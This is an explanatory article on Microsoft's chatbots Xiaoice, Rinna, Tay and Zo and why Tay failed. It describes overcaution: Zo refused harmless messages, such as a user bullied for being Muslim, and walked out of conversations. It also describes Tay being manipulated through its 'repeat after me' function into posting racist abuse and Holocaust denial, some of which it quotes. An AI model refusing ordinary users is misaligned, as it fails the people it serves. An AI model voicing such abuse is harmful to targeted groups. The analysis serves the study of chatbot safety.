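# Lili Cheng on Microsoft's social chatbots: Xiaoice, Rinna, Tay and Zo

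## Lili Cheng and the family of Microsoft chatbots

Lili Cheng is a designer and research executive at Microsoft. From 2009 to 2016 she ran FUSE Labs, the group that built the chatbot Tay. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down within a day because it was posting racist abuse. Microsoft also had an older and far more successful chatbot in China, Xiaoice ("Little Ice"), and one in Japan, Rinna. It later released Zo as Tay's American successor. Between 2016 and 2019 Cheng talked about Xiaoice and Tay in interviews, podcasts and conference talks. Her account of why Xiaoice succeeded and Tay failed is that of a Microsoft insider, though her lab built only Tay.

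### Cheng's career

Cheng trained as an architect and worked on large urban projects in Tokyo and Los Angeles before moving into software. She joined Apple in 1993 and Microsoft two years later, according to *Lili Cheng*, a profile on the site Women of IxD (interaction design). Her early work at Microsoft included Comic Chat, a program that laid out typed messages as a comic strip and shipped with an early version of Internet Explorer. She later founded a research group on social computing and ran the user experience teams for Windows Vista.

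FUSE stood for Future Social Experiences. Years before the lab put a bot on Twitter, its Bing Social project took in the full stream of public posts from Twitter and Facebook to find fresh links for Microsoft's search engine. Cheng's team also made the Bot Framework, a toolkit that lets developers write a chatbot once and run it on several messaging apps. It came out in the spring of 2016, and 45,000 developers were using it by that autumn. Cheng later oversaw Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents for businesses.

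As of July 30, 2026, Microsoft's profile *Lili Cheng* listed her as corporate vice president and managing director of Microsoft Research Americas, a post that covers the laboratories in Redmond, New England, New York City and Montreal. An older company biography, still online, lists her in the Copilot Studio job, which may be why descriptions of her current role conflict.

### Companions and assistants

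A social chatbot is a program built to keep people company in open-ended conversation rather than to complete a task. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018), all at Microsoft, contrast social chatbots with what they call intelligent personal assistants, such as Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. An assistant does its job well when the user asks for a restaurant or a reminder, gets it quickly and leaves, whereas the makers of a social chatbot want the user to keep talking.

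In one of their examples, a user asks Xiaoice for the area of China, and it gives the figure and adds that this is about the size of the United States. In another, a user asks the time, and Xiaoice first makes a related remark that might draw out why the user wants to know. It gives the time only at the end, then asks whether the user is planning a trip. The second exchange would be poor service from an assistant, but a companion is designed to have this kind of conversation.

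The two kinds of program therefore need different measures of success. Xiaoice's developers measure its success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges between bot and user in one sitting (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*). They put personal assistants at between 1 and 3, and Xiaoice at 23 by 2018.

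In practice the distinction is less clear. By 2018 Xiaoice had more than 230 "skills", including weather reports and control of household devices. Zhou and colleagues concede that such skills can shorten conversations, but argue that a useful companion earns more trust in the long run. Microsoft was slower to bring Xiaoice's techniques to Cortana. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* that Peter Lee, then Microsoft's head of research, said in March 2016 that the company was not ready to do this.

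A social chatbot also has a persona, a fixed character that it presents to everyone. To choose Xiaoice's persona for the Chinese messaging app WeChat, its team collected the conversations of millions of people and marked each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether the conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the "desired" group were young women, so the team made Xiaoice a sympathetic, funny 18-year-old girl.

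### Who built which bot

Microsoft's profile of Cheng lists "agents including Xiaoice and Tay!" among her projects. The credit for Tay is straightforward, since a 2016 profile in Fastco.Design identified her as director of the lab that developed it. This is consistent with Microsoft's launch-day announcement, which credited its Bing search unit and its research arm, where Cheng's lab, FUSE, was based.

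Nothing shows that Cheng designed Xiaoice, and her credit for it is loose at best. She did not co-write the technical paper, which has four authors, two of whom worked in Beijing. KrASIA, a news site covering Asian technology, traces the bot to a small China-based project in Microsoft's Asia-Pacific R&D Group. Microsoft says that Cheng's work on conversational software began in 2015, and Xiaoice had been running since May 2014. In 2016 VentureBeat credited Xiaoice, Rinna and Tay to Microsoft Research, but that looks like shorthand. Most likely Xiaoice fell under a wider programme that Cheng later helped to lead, and she presented it to American audiences.

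No source shows her in any role on Rinna or Zo, and her profile mentions neither. The closest link is a November 2018 post on responsible bots, published by Microsoft under her name, which refers to "our more recent work with tools such as Cortana and Zo", where "our" means Microsoft's. In the autumn of 2016, weeks before Zo appeared, she told VentureBeat that readers "should assume we're doing other experiments". She may well have known that a successor to Tay was coming, but this doesn't show that she ran it.

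| Bot | Country and launch | Main platforms | Persona | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoice | China, May 29, 2014 | WeChat, later Weibo, QQ and others | Affectionate, witty 18-year-old girl | Separate company since July 2020 |
| Rinna | Japan, 2015 | LINE | Xiaoice's counterpart for Japanese users | Probably left Microsoft with Xiaoice in 2020 |
| Tay | United States, March 23, 2016 | Twitter, GroupMe, Kik | Sarcastic 19-year-old American girl | Offline after about 16 hours |
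| Zo | United States, December 2016 | Kik, later Facebook Messenger and GroupMe | Xiaoice's counterpart for American users, with heavy topic filters | Closed by Microsoft in 2019 |

In *Much more than a chatbot*, a feature about Xiaoice, Microsoft said that the same framework also ran Rinna in Japan and Indonesia, Zo in the United States, and another bot, Ruuh, in India. Tay's relation to Xiaoice is less certain. In their table of Xiaoice's generations, Zhou and colleagues first list the United States as a launch region in August 2016, five months after Tay was launched and withdrawn. Lee described Tay as an attempt to find out whether "an AI like this" would captivate people in a very different culture. Xiaoice was therefore the inspiration for Tay, but Microsoft's statements leave open how much software the two shared.

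Microsoft announced on July 13, 2020, that it would spin off Xiaoice as an independent company. Li Di, who co-wrote the technical paper, became chief executive, and Harry Shum, formerly Microsoft's executive vice president for AI and research, became chairman. In the interview that KrASIA translated, Li gave speed and local marketing as the reasons. He said the business had passed 100 million yuan (about $14.6 million) in revenue without its own sales team, but that a large company could not move as fast as an independent one.

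Li named Japan and Indonesia, the two countries where Rinna ran, among the markets he wanted to develop first. The team that left also had staff in Tokyo, so Rinna very probably went with it. It is unclear whether either bot still has a large following in 2026.

### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23, 2016, for Americans aged 18 to 24. The company said it built the bot by mining public data and using material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay could answer messages and caption photographs, and it captioned a selfie of Cheng, then 51, as the "cougar in the room". Microsoft advertised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

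Some users set out to make Tay say vile things. The easiest way was to tell it to "repeat after me", and it would post whatever came next under its own name. Microsoft has never said publicly whether its engineers built in this function or the bot learned the behaviour. Tay also posted offensive replies that were not repetitions. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that "it was made up", and it used a sexual insult against Zoë Quinn, a game developer who had already been the target of an online harassment campaign.

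Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, wrote the next morning that Microsoft had apparently not set Tay to automatically block racist labels and common expletives. Lee later insisted that there had been "a lot of filtering". Tay did give safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014, so Microsoft had restricted at least a few subjects. But users still got slurs and Holocaust denial past the restrictions.

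Microsoft deleted many of the posts and suspended the account about 16 hours after launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

The company's explanation shifted over the following two days. In its first statement, on Thursday, Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project" and added, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The same day, an unnamed spokesperson blamed users, telling the trade magazine eWeek that there had been "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*).

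On Friday, March 25, Lee apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), writing that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets. He said the team had tested Tay with varied groups of users and under stress, and had prepared for many kinds of abuse. It then chose Twitter because it wanted a very large number of people to talk to the bot. Within the first 24 hours, according to Lee, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability that the team had missed.

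Lee took "full responsibility" for failing to foresee this, which he called a critical oversight. He wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. He did not say what the vulnerability was, as the BBC's Dave Lee pointed out at the time in *Tay*, so outsiders cannot tell from the apology whether the weak point was the repeat function, the learning, the filters or some mixture of them.

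Five days later, on March 30, staff accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. The bot posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and has not relaunched it.

### Where Cheng spoke about the bots

Most of what Cheng said about Tay and Xiaoice dates from the first year after Tay's failure. She spoke to the technology site Recode on April 6, 2016, two weeks after Tay's launch. Women of IxD quotes that interview for her view that the lesson of Tay was less about bots themselves than about "the humans who use them". The Fast Company profile appeared later that month.

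Cheng also gave a keynote at an artificial intelligence conference in New York that year, and the organiser, O'Reilly, published a highlight as *Humanizing AI development: Lessons from China and Xiaoice at Microsoft*. In September she discussed both bots on an O'Reilly podcast, which *Lili Cheng on bot personalities* (Bruner, 2016) introduces. She also spoke at O'Reilly's Bot Day in San Francisco on October 19. The VentureBeat interview, from the same season, is useful because it prints her answers at length, but it also includes David Forstrom, Microsoft's director of conversational computing, whose remarks need to be distinguished from hers.

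After that the occasions thin out:

- April 2017: a 32-minute podcast, the Financial Times' *Engineering your own chatbot* (2017), on what Microsoft had learnt from Tay.
- 2018: a podcast interview with the software company Intercom, which published it as *Microsoft's Lili Cheng on making bots more human* and which dealt partly with when a bot should have a personality at all.
- November 2018: the signed post on responsible bots.
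- January 2019: a short video of a talk she had given at a 2018 event held by the chipmaker Micron, posted as Micron's *Conversational AI* (2019), in which she held up Xiaoice as a success.
- 2019: an interview with the *Seattle Times*.

Much of this material is audio, and all of it is at least seven years old. The bots Cheng described mostly predate today's large language models. According to Zhou and colleagues, Xiaoice began by retrieving stored replies and did not get a neural network that composed new ones until its fifth generation, in August 2017, more than a year after Tay.

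## Why Xiaoice thrived and Tay failed

Cheng explained Tay's failure by saying that Microsoft had not thought hard enough about the people who would talk to it. In the April 2016 Recode interview that Women of IxD quotes, she wanted designers to think more about users, how conversation works and "social norms".

In June 2016 she was more specific at Botness, a two-day meeting of bot developers she had helped organise. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft chatbot is insulting people again, and that's a good thing*, she said that a bot people use with friends or in small groups is different from one that is "really public and on the internet". The difference "just surprised us", she said, and Microsoft "probably should've thought more" about it. Before launch, the team had worried most that nobody would pay attention to Tay.

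Microsoft later analysed the Twitter data to find out who had fed Tay its worst material. Cheng said "gamer trolls" were at the core, along with anti-feminists, Trump supporters and a lot of people from the technology world. She also thought Tay had done better in group chats, though VentureBeat gives no figures.

At O'Reilly's New York conference that year, Cheng compared the two bots. Eponymous Pickle's *Cultural Differences in Chatbots* (2016) reproduces part of Katyanna Quach's press report on the talk. Cheng described Xiaoice's success in China and the decision to try a bot on American Twitter. She asked, "What could go wrong?" and the audience laughed.

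By 2018 Cheng held a more general principle, that a bot's personality has to fit its setting. She told Intercom that a translation bot in Skype needs hardly any character, because a strong one would get in the way. The insurer Progressive has a bot that talks like Flo, the character in its advertising, and Cheng thought even Flo might talk differently to teenagers than to an older audience. She said that for foreign markets, some companies write the dialogue by hand in each language to match local slang, while others make do with machine translation.

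This combined account is reasonable. A cheeky persona may work well among friends and badly in front of strangers, some of whom are looking for a target. But the account is very broad, and we can't tell from it which decision went wrong.

### Tay's design

Caroline Sinders, who tested and designed chatbot software professionally, blamed Tay's failure on particular design decisions. In *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016), published the day after Tay's launch, she argued that the kinds of message such a bot receives most often have the most influence on what it says. If many users send racist messages and the designers have set no limits to counter them, the bot becomes more racist.

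Microsoft's staff had given Tay prepared replies about Eric Garner, so they evidently knew how to set limits. According to Sinders, they had not prepared replies about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate, an online harassment campaign aimed largely at women in the games industry. She thought this was a large oversight because Twitter already had a long history of harassment. If a bot "can be taught to be racist", she wrote, it has a design flaw for which the designer is responsible.

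Tay's repeat function made matters worse. Fortune (2016) pointed out that older chatbots such as SmarterChild also repeated users' statements to keep the conversation going. This is harmless in a private chat, where only the user sees the repeated words, but Tay posted them publicly on Twitter.

Repetition doesn't explain the offensive replies Tay composed itself, such as its Holocaust denial. Outsiders can't tell whether Tay picked up such lines from users that day or from public data Microsoft had mined before launch. Sinders argues that when a bot learns from users, what some people say to it changes what it says to everyone. This explanation is therefore plausible but unproven for any particular tweet.

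Microsoft's best reply is that no laboratory can foresee every kind of abuse. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* quotes Peter Lee as saying that developers must "iterate with many people and often in public forums". This is a fair defence of public testing, but a weaker one of starting on Twitter with an open invitation and a bot that would repeat anything. The communication researchers Neff and Nagy argued that neither the users nor the software alone can explain the collapse. They proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for the way people and a program shape each other's behaviour.

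Some evidence also suggests that Xiaoice was harder to corrupt. McEleny (2016) reported in *Microsoft's WeChat-based AI bot Xiaobing isn't racist like Tay* that Charlie Custer, an editor at the news site Tech in Asia, typed some of the things people had said to Tay into Xiaoice on WeChat. Custer questioned how sophisticated the bot was, but it resisted the provocations and nearly concluded that Custer was a bad person.

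This was one journalist's informal trial, but Xiaoice's developers had good reason to have dealt with such prompts already. WeChat had banned the bot in 2014 over privacy and foul language, and it returned only after Microsoft had worked with WeChat to make it safer. When Custer tested Xiaoice, it had been in use for almost two years and had been fixed at least once, whereas Tay had only just been released to the public.

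### Censorship in China

Soon after Tay's failure, Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica suggested a different reason, which is quoted in Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us*. He argued that Chinese censors delete forbidden messages, so users could not teach Xiaoice about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that people also hold back because they could lose their accounts. Bright offered this as an intuition and added that researchers were probably still trying to work out the answer.

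Later that year, CNNMoney and China Digital Times found that Xiaoice dodged questions about Tiananmen and "Steamed Bun Xi", a nickname for President Xi Jinping. When a user's question included the words "topple the Communist Party", it answered, "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab." It also avoided discussing Donald Trump.

An unnamed Microsoft spokesperson then confirmed that the company had "implemented filtering on a range of topics", but would not say which topics or whether they included politically sensitive ones (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*).

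Microsoft built Xiaoice's topic filter, which makes the bot refuse or change the subject when a listed topic comes up. Even if the company did so to satisfy the Chinese state, the filter is also evidence for the design explanation, because Microsoft could have given Tay a longer list of topics to avoid. Only the policing of users is specific to China, and nobody has measured how much it protected Xiaoice.

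The known evasions also concern politics, whereas Tay's worst posts were racist or misogynist, or denied the Holocaust. A filter that blocks mentions of Tiananmen would not stop an ethnic slur. Fear of losing their accounts might deter users from posting slurs, if they expected the platform to punish abuse as well as dissent.

Sampi, a marketing firm that works in China, objected that Siri, Alexa and Cortana had no such trouble despite operating outside Chinese censorship. Those programs are a poor comparison because they are assistants and do not post in public; the Japanese bot Rinna is a better one.

 

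### What users expected

Microsoft introduced Tay as an AI with "no chill" and marketed Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear". In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested whether such descriptions, which they call metaphors, change how people respond to a bot.

In their first experiment, Americans planned a holiday with the help of what they thought was a travel bot, but customer-support workers were typing the replies. Before the chat, each participant read that the bot was modelled on a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", or read no description. The researchers chose the four descriptions to combine high or low competence with high or low warmth. The workers did not know which description a participant had seen. The team excluded 13 people who suspected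 they were talking to a human, which left 140 participants.

People liked the bot more when they had expected less of it. On a five-point scale, their intention to keep using it averaged 4.25 after a low-competence description and 3.42 after a high-competence one. Describing the bot as warm made no detectable difference to that intention, but it did make participants more willing to cooperate with the bot. Low expectations have a drawback for marketers, though, because in another of the team's experiments, people who had not yet tried a bot were more drawn to one that sounded competent and warm.

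Krishna applied these results to real products in Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021). On this reading, Tay's slogan conveyed little warmth and attracted antisocial users, while Xiaoice's slogan presented it as a sympathetic listener and got a friendlier response.

The experiment matches Tay's case only loosely. Tay's persona was close to the "inexperienced teenager", and low competence was an advantage in the experiment, so only the result on warmth helps explain Tay's failure. The participants were also paid to book a trip, and none of them were trying to make the bot say something vile. A slogan like Tay's may well have encouraged people who wanted to do that, but the experiment did not test this. Khadpe and colleagues concede that their findings "cannot explain the whole story" of the two bots.

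### Cultural attitudes to chatbots

Perhaps Chinese users wanted a companion more than Americans did. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, compared 753,807 American tweets about chatbots and voice assistants with 199,089 posts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The posts dated from July 2017 to January 2023, and the researchers used software to sort them by topic.

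| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about tasks, such as setting alarms | 44.2% | 10.9% |
| Posts about social use, such as joking or flirting | 3.7% | 16.8% |
| Posts on political topics | 2.2% | 0% |
| Association with positive emotion (−2 to +2) | 0.024 | 0.265 |
| Association with warmth (−2 to +2) | 0.895 | 0.223 |

Chinese users wrote about these programs more as a source of pleasure, and Americans more as tools. The researchers suggest that this may reflect an East Asian tendency to see a spirit in objects, but they did not test the idea. But Americans associated the programs with warmth more strongly in their posts than Chinese users did.

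The percentages also leave out more than half of the posts in each country, which the software did not assign to a topic. The lack of political posts on Weibo could reflect culture or censorship. For companions, the researchers compared only one product in each country, Replika and Xiaoice, so a difference between the products could look like a difference between the cultures.

Newer studies better support a difference in general attitudes than in reactions to a particular bot. *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which 394 Americans and 401 Chinese read a person's conversations with ChatGPT about mental health. The Chinese participants gave higher ratings, whatever the style of the replies. The Americans rated the bot lower when it used emojis and preferred longer exchanges. But many Chinese ratings were at the top of the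 scale, which may have hidden smaller effects of style.

*CompanionSim* (2026) found large differences between four countries in people's baseline views of chatbots, but no significant difference in how they reacted to companion-like behaviour. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) reports that people in countries culturally more distant from the United States tended to see a chatbot as more human, but the correlation of 0.52 was not statistically significant (p = 0.127).

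A bigger problem is that these studies measure the attitudes of whole populations, while Tay's trouble came largely from a hostile minority. Average attitudes may help explain why so many people in China enjoyed Xiaoice, but they are much less useful for explaining why some Americans attacked Tay.

### Rinna in Japan

Rinna used technology related to Xiaoice's, and Japan has no Chinese-style censorship. Microsoft launched it on the messaging app LINE on July 31, 2015, with the persona of a high-school girl. More than 300,000 people added it as a friend in the first week, according to The Japan Times' *Microsoft says Line's popular Rinna character is new way to engage customers* (2015). Ken Sano, a business development manager at Microsoft, said traffic was 15 times what the company had expected.

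Before the Stanford result on low expectations, Sano had explained Rinna's appeal in a similar way. Rinna sometimes answered a question with something completely unrelated, Sano said, "but because it's a high school girl, you forgive it".

Rinna also had a public Twitter account, which makes the comparison with Tay closer. SoraNews24's *As Microsoft US's AI chatbot turns racist troll, Japan's won't shut up* (2016) described the account in the week after Tay's collapse. Rinna complained about hay fever and tweeted that its dream was to eradicate all Japanese cedar pollen. On LINE it was obsessed with anime. It was so civil and lifelike that many users wondered whether a human was running it.

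SoraNews24 half-jokingly attributed the contrast to the two countries' internet cultures. It did not establish how much Rinna's tweets depended on what users said to the bot. If Microsoft's staff wrote or checked them, the polite tweets are poor evidence about Japanese users.

Rinna's one reported scare came that October, on a new blog promoting its acting debut in *Yo ni mo Kimyo na Monogatari*, a television series of eerie tales. Rinna wrote, "I hate everyone," and said that it wanted to disappear, according to Resonate's *Microsoft Japan's A.I. teenage chatbot Rinna has fallen into deep, suicidal depression* (2016). The despair was probably part of the publicity and not something users had taught the bot.

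Cheng seems never to have discussed Rinna by name in print. She came closest in the Intercom interview, where she said that Xiaoice's technology was behind many other characters in Japan and China, and gave Pokémon as an example.

### How successful was Xiaoice?

Like Tay, Xiaoice lost a major platform soon after launch, but it got a second chance. Cheng said at Botness that the bot grew out of a hackathon and a collaboration between Microsoft's Asian and Bing teams. It had joined 1.5 million chat groups and talked to 10 million users when WeChat shut it down in 2014. She thought the speed of the shutdown had "increased the hype a little".

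Xiaoice was in trouble again in the summer of 2017. Tencent, which owns WeChat, removed it from its chat app after the bot said its "China dream is to go to America", according to Darrow (2017) in *Uh Oh*, citing the Financial Times. The "China dream" is Xi's slogan for national revival. Tencent also removed BabyQ, another company's bot, which had answered no when a user asked if it loved the Communist Party. Microsoft had confirmed about eight months earlier that it filtered Xiaoice's topics, so neither the filter nor the wider censorship had kept the bot out of political trouble.

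Xiaoice is popular, but its popularity is hard to measure. Microsoft reported 40 million users in 2016. In January 2019 Micron described Xiaoice as a WeChat bot with more than 650 million users. The developers' own figure of 660 million covers everyone who had subscribed since 2014, whether or not they were still active, in five countries and on more than 40 platforms. It also appears to include Rinna and the other sister bots. In 2020 Khadpe and colleagues referred only to "millions of monthly users", a much lower but less precise figure.

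### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Rinna is good evidence that a Microsoft social chatbot could be popular and civil without Chinese censorship, though censorship may still have helped Xiaoice. American culture did not make failure inevitable, since Zo, Tay's heavily filtered successor, stayed online in the United States until 2019.

The design explanation has the most direct support. Tay's repeat function accounts for some of its worst posts, whether or not culture or slogans also played a part, and Microsoft could have removed the function. It is still unknown how much of the remaining abuse came from learning, weak filters or Tay's initial data.

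The evidence also can't separate the effects of persona, culture and public exposure, because Tay differed from Xiaoice in all three and had much less time to improve. Comparing Tay with Rinna doesn't separate them either, because Rinna had a gentler persona, a Japanese audience and almost eight months on LINE before Tay appeared.

Microsoft could have checked Cheng's claim about public and private settings more easily than the rest of her account. Tay ran on Kik and GroupMe as well as Twitter, with the same persona and for the same age group. Comparing its conversations on the three services would have shown whether it behaved better in small groups, but Microsoft does not appear to have published such a comparison.

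## Zo's topic filters and the remarks that got through

Microsoft quietly released its next American chatbot, Zo, on the messaging app Kik, where people had to request an invitation to talk to it. A Twitter user named Tom Hounsell found it there in early December 2016. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* that a company spokesperson described Zo as an experiment in "advancing conversational capabilities". Microsoft (2016) officially announced the bot on December 13.

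Much of Microsoft's caution with Zo came from Tay's failure. This time the company started on Kik alone, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (2016). Zo also had stricter limits on what it would discuss. When the technology site MSPoweruser asked about Donald Trump, then president-elect, Zo answered, "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss."

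Zo's persona was a teenage girl who played games, sent silly animated pictures and gushed about celebrities. Its website described it as "AI with #friendgoals". When one early user asked if it had family, Zo replied that it had recorded the sitcom *Modern Family* and asked if that counted. Microsoft later put the bot on Facebook Messenger, Skype, Twitter and GroupMe.

### What Microsoft disclosed

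In its launch feature, Microsoft said Zo learned from "the vast social content of the Internet" and from conversations with people, and had "strong checks and balances" against exploitation. A spokesperson later said Zo used neural networks, including long short-term memory networks, which read text in sequence and carry information forward from earlier words. The spokesperson also mentioned rules and "real-time human injection". Microsoft did not explain that phrase, which may mean that staff wrote or changed some replies during conversations.

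BuzzFeed News reported in July 2017 that Microsoft had drawn Zo's personality from publicly available conversations and some private chats. It also reported that Zo had the same underlying technology as Tay, although Microsoft called Zo's version more evolved. Zo also used Xiaoice's framework, so if the report is correct, Tay probably shared more software with Xiaoice than Microsoft's statements make clear.

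Microsoft did not say which topics it had blocked or how the filter recognised them, so how the filter worked can only be inferred from Zo's behaviour. The sentence Zo gave MSPoweruser about Trump turned up again seven months later, when a BuzzFeed reporter typed "Sarah palin", so Zo was very probably returning a stored reply whenever something marked a message as political. The trigger could have been a list of forbidden words or a classifier (a program trained to sort messages by topic) that gave too much weight to single words, and Zo's replies would look much the same either way.

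### Harmless messages that Zo refused

In July 2018, Quartz published *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, the most detailed test of Zo's false positives, harmless messages that a filter blocks. Its writer had talked to Zo on and off for more than a year, on Messenger and Kik.

When the writer typed "I get bullied sometimes", Zo said it hated that this was happening and asked for details. When the writer typed "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo said it had "no interest in chatting about religion", or told the writer to stop talking about politics. The messages differ only in the words "for being Muslim", so those words almost certainly caused the refusal. The message had nothing to do with politics, so the filter may have grouped religion and politics together.

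Zo also reacted badly when the writer said that a song it had just sent was "played at my bar mitzvah". But when the writer mentioned having church on Sunday, Zo answered, "sure, but I have to go to work after." This comparison is weaker because the two sentences differ in more than the religion. Quartz does not report how Zo responded to a user who said they were bullied for being Christian, which would have been a better test of whether the filter treated religions differently. Microsoft declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" set off the filter.

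For much of that year, mentioning Iraq or Iran also triggered the filter, even in a greeting. If the user kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo ended the conversation, in one case with "like im better than u bye."

### Remarks the filter let through

Zo's best-known false negatives, unwanted replies that a filter lets through, had come a year earlier. Zo criticized the Quran in its fourth message to the BuzzFeed reporter. According to Neowin's *Shades of Tay*, Zo had just refused to discuss Palin when the reporter asked what it thought about healthcare. It replied, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent."

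The question didn't mention religion, so it wouldn't have triggered a filter that checked only the user's message. The reply mentioned the Quran but misspelt it, so a filter that used a list of standard spellings would have missed it too. The misspelling also suggests that Zo took the line, or most of it, from something a person had written about Islam. This would fit what Microsoft said about the source of Zo's personality.

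The reporter also sent Zo just Osama bin Laden's name. Zo answered that his capture "came after years of intelligence gathering under more than one administration". American forces actually killed bin Laden and did not capture him. The opinion is mild, but Microsoft had programmed Zo to avoid politics, and a filter that reacted to Palin's name did not react to bin Laden's.

In a third case, no single word was offensive. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes a conversation with Zo from September 2017. (O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research.) The researchers told the bot about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. When they asked what it thought, making a typing error, Zo answered "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from southeastern North America. The researchers suspect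 that Zo had linked the band to Indigenous peoples in general and produced the name of one of them. They considered this racist because it treated thousands of distinct nations as interchangeable.

Zo also made fun of Microsoft's products, which the company had apparently not listed as a sensitive topic. According to techpartner.news' *Microsoft's new chatbot Zo has gone rogue, slams Windows 10*, Zo told users that "Windows XP is better than Windows 8" and that it was still on Windows 7. The article suggests that trolls had taught Zo these lines but gives no evidence, and Zo could just as easily have learned them from ordinary online complaints about Windows.

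### Why screening for words fails in both directions

A simple word filter blocks any text that contains an item on a list. Schlesinger and colleagues give the example of wordfilter, a free program for Twitter bots that throws out a planned tweet if any part of it matches the list. Because the list includes the first letters of some slurs, the program also blocks "Pakistan" and "homogenous". Its creator, Kazemi, said he was willing to lose a few such words "in order to avoid false negatives".

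The same trade-off applies to every item on such a list. Adding a word can't increase the number of false negatives or reduce the number of false positives. Suppose one in 100 messages containing the word "Muslim" is an attempt to provoke the bot. Blocking the word then turns away 99 harmless messages for every hostile one, which makes sense only if a successful provocation does more than 99 times as much damage as a needless refusal. After Tay, Microsoft may well have thought it did, since one bad reply could make headlines, while most refusals were seen only by the user who got one.

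Zo's filter could have checked the reply instead of the message. This would probably have fixed the bullying case, because Zo's usual sympathetic answer contains nothing objectionable. It might also have stopped the Quran remark, if the check could recognise the misspelling. But wordfilter checks what a bot is about to say and still blocks "Pakistan", so a word-based reply check also has false positives. Such a check also misses short replies that are harmful only in context, such as "totally agree" in answer to a racist message.

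To catch that, or the Choctaw reply, the filter has to consider the message and the reply together, and sometimes the earlier conversation. This was much harder in 2017 than it is now. Schlesinger and colleagues wrote that research on language processing had concentrated on producing grammatical sentences and largely neglected how context changes their meaning. People also find it hard to judge meaning from context. In Quartz's example, "We're all Jews here" is probably friendly, while "They're all Jews here" may not be.

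A system that uses more of the context can make fewer errors of both kinds. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 openly available language models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). On one set of prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones, while Airavata-7B's rates were 40.70% and 11.70%. The rates of unsafe answers are less reliable than the refusal rates because the two AI judges often disagreed about them. Even so, a bot that refuses often is not necessarily safe.

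### Microsoft's defence and the alternatives

Microsoft told BuzzFeed that replies like the one about the Quran were rare and that it had taken action to eliminate them. It was "pretty happy" with Zo's progress, in BuzzFeed's paraphrase, and planned to keep the bot running. It said it objected to the controversial answers because they would not encourage people to keep talking to Zo.

The company gave no figure for "rare". If one reply in 1,000 were like this, a user would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing one in the first four messages. But the reporter was deliberately raising sensitive subjects, and testers who find nothing don't usually publish. So BuzzFeed's result casts some doubt on Microsoft's claim but does not refute it.

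A year later a spokesperson told Quartz that the checks were there "to protect her from exploitation" and that the company continued to "refine her boundaries". There is some support for the second claim, because Zo became less abrupt about a few terms shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft for comment. When a user mentioned "Jews" or "Arabs", it now tried to change the subject, but it still left the conversation if the user persisted. Its responses to the other triggers Quartz had described did not improve.

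It is hard to tell whether the filter protected Zo from exploitation. Microsoft told BuzzFeed that it had seen no coordinated attempts to corrupt Zo like those Tay had faced. The filter may have discouraged them, but Zo also began in private chats, where trolls had no audience, and that may have protected it just as well.

Quartz called Zo's behaviour "censorship without context". It argued that teenagers, Zo's intended audience, are much more likely than trolls to mention a bar mitzvah, and asked what would happen if a girl told Zo that other children were bullying her for wearing a hijab. The objection is strong because the people most likely to set off the filter by accident were often members of the groups it was presumably meant to protect. The headline's claim that Zo was worse than Tay is harder to defend, because Tay publicly posted racist abuse and Holocaust denial.

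Quartz also interviewed two companies that handled trolls differently. Automat, which made conversational software for businesses, used "troll models" to distinguish people who swore at a bot for fun from customers with an angry but genuine request. Pandorabots, which ran a platform for building chatbots, restricted what its bots could learn. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, said that a bot could remember details within one person's conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything it retained for all users. According to Kunze, trolls from the message board 4chan had tried and failed several times to corrupt the company's bot Mitsuku.

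Both companies were promoting their own products, and Quartz did not test their claims. Pandorabots' method addresses Tay's problem well, since users can't teach a bot to be abusive if someone reviews everything it learns from them. It also doesn't require the bot to turn away a bullied Muslim teenager. But it would have stopped the Quran remark only if Zo had learned the line from users after launch. If the line was already in the training data, someone would have had to check that data too, which is a far bigger job.

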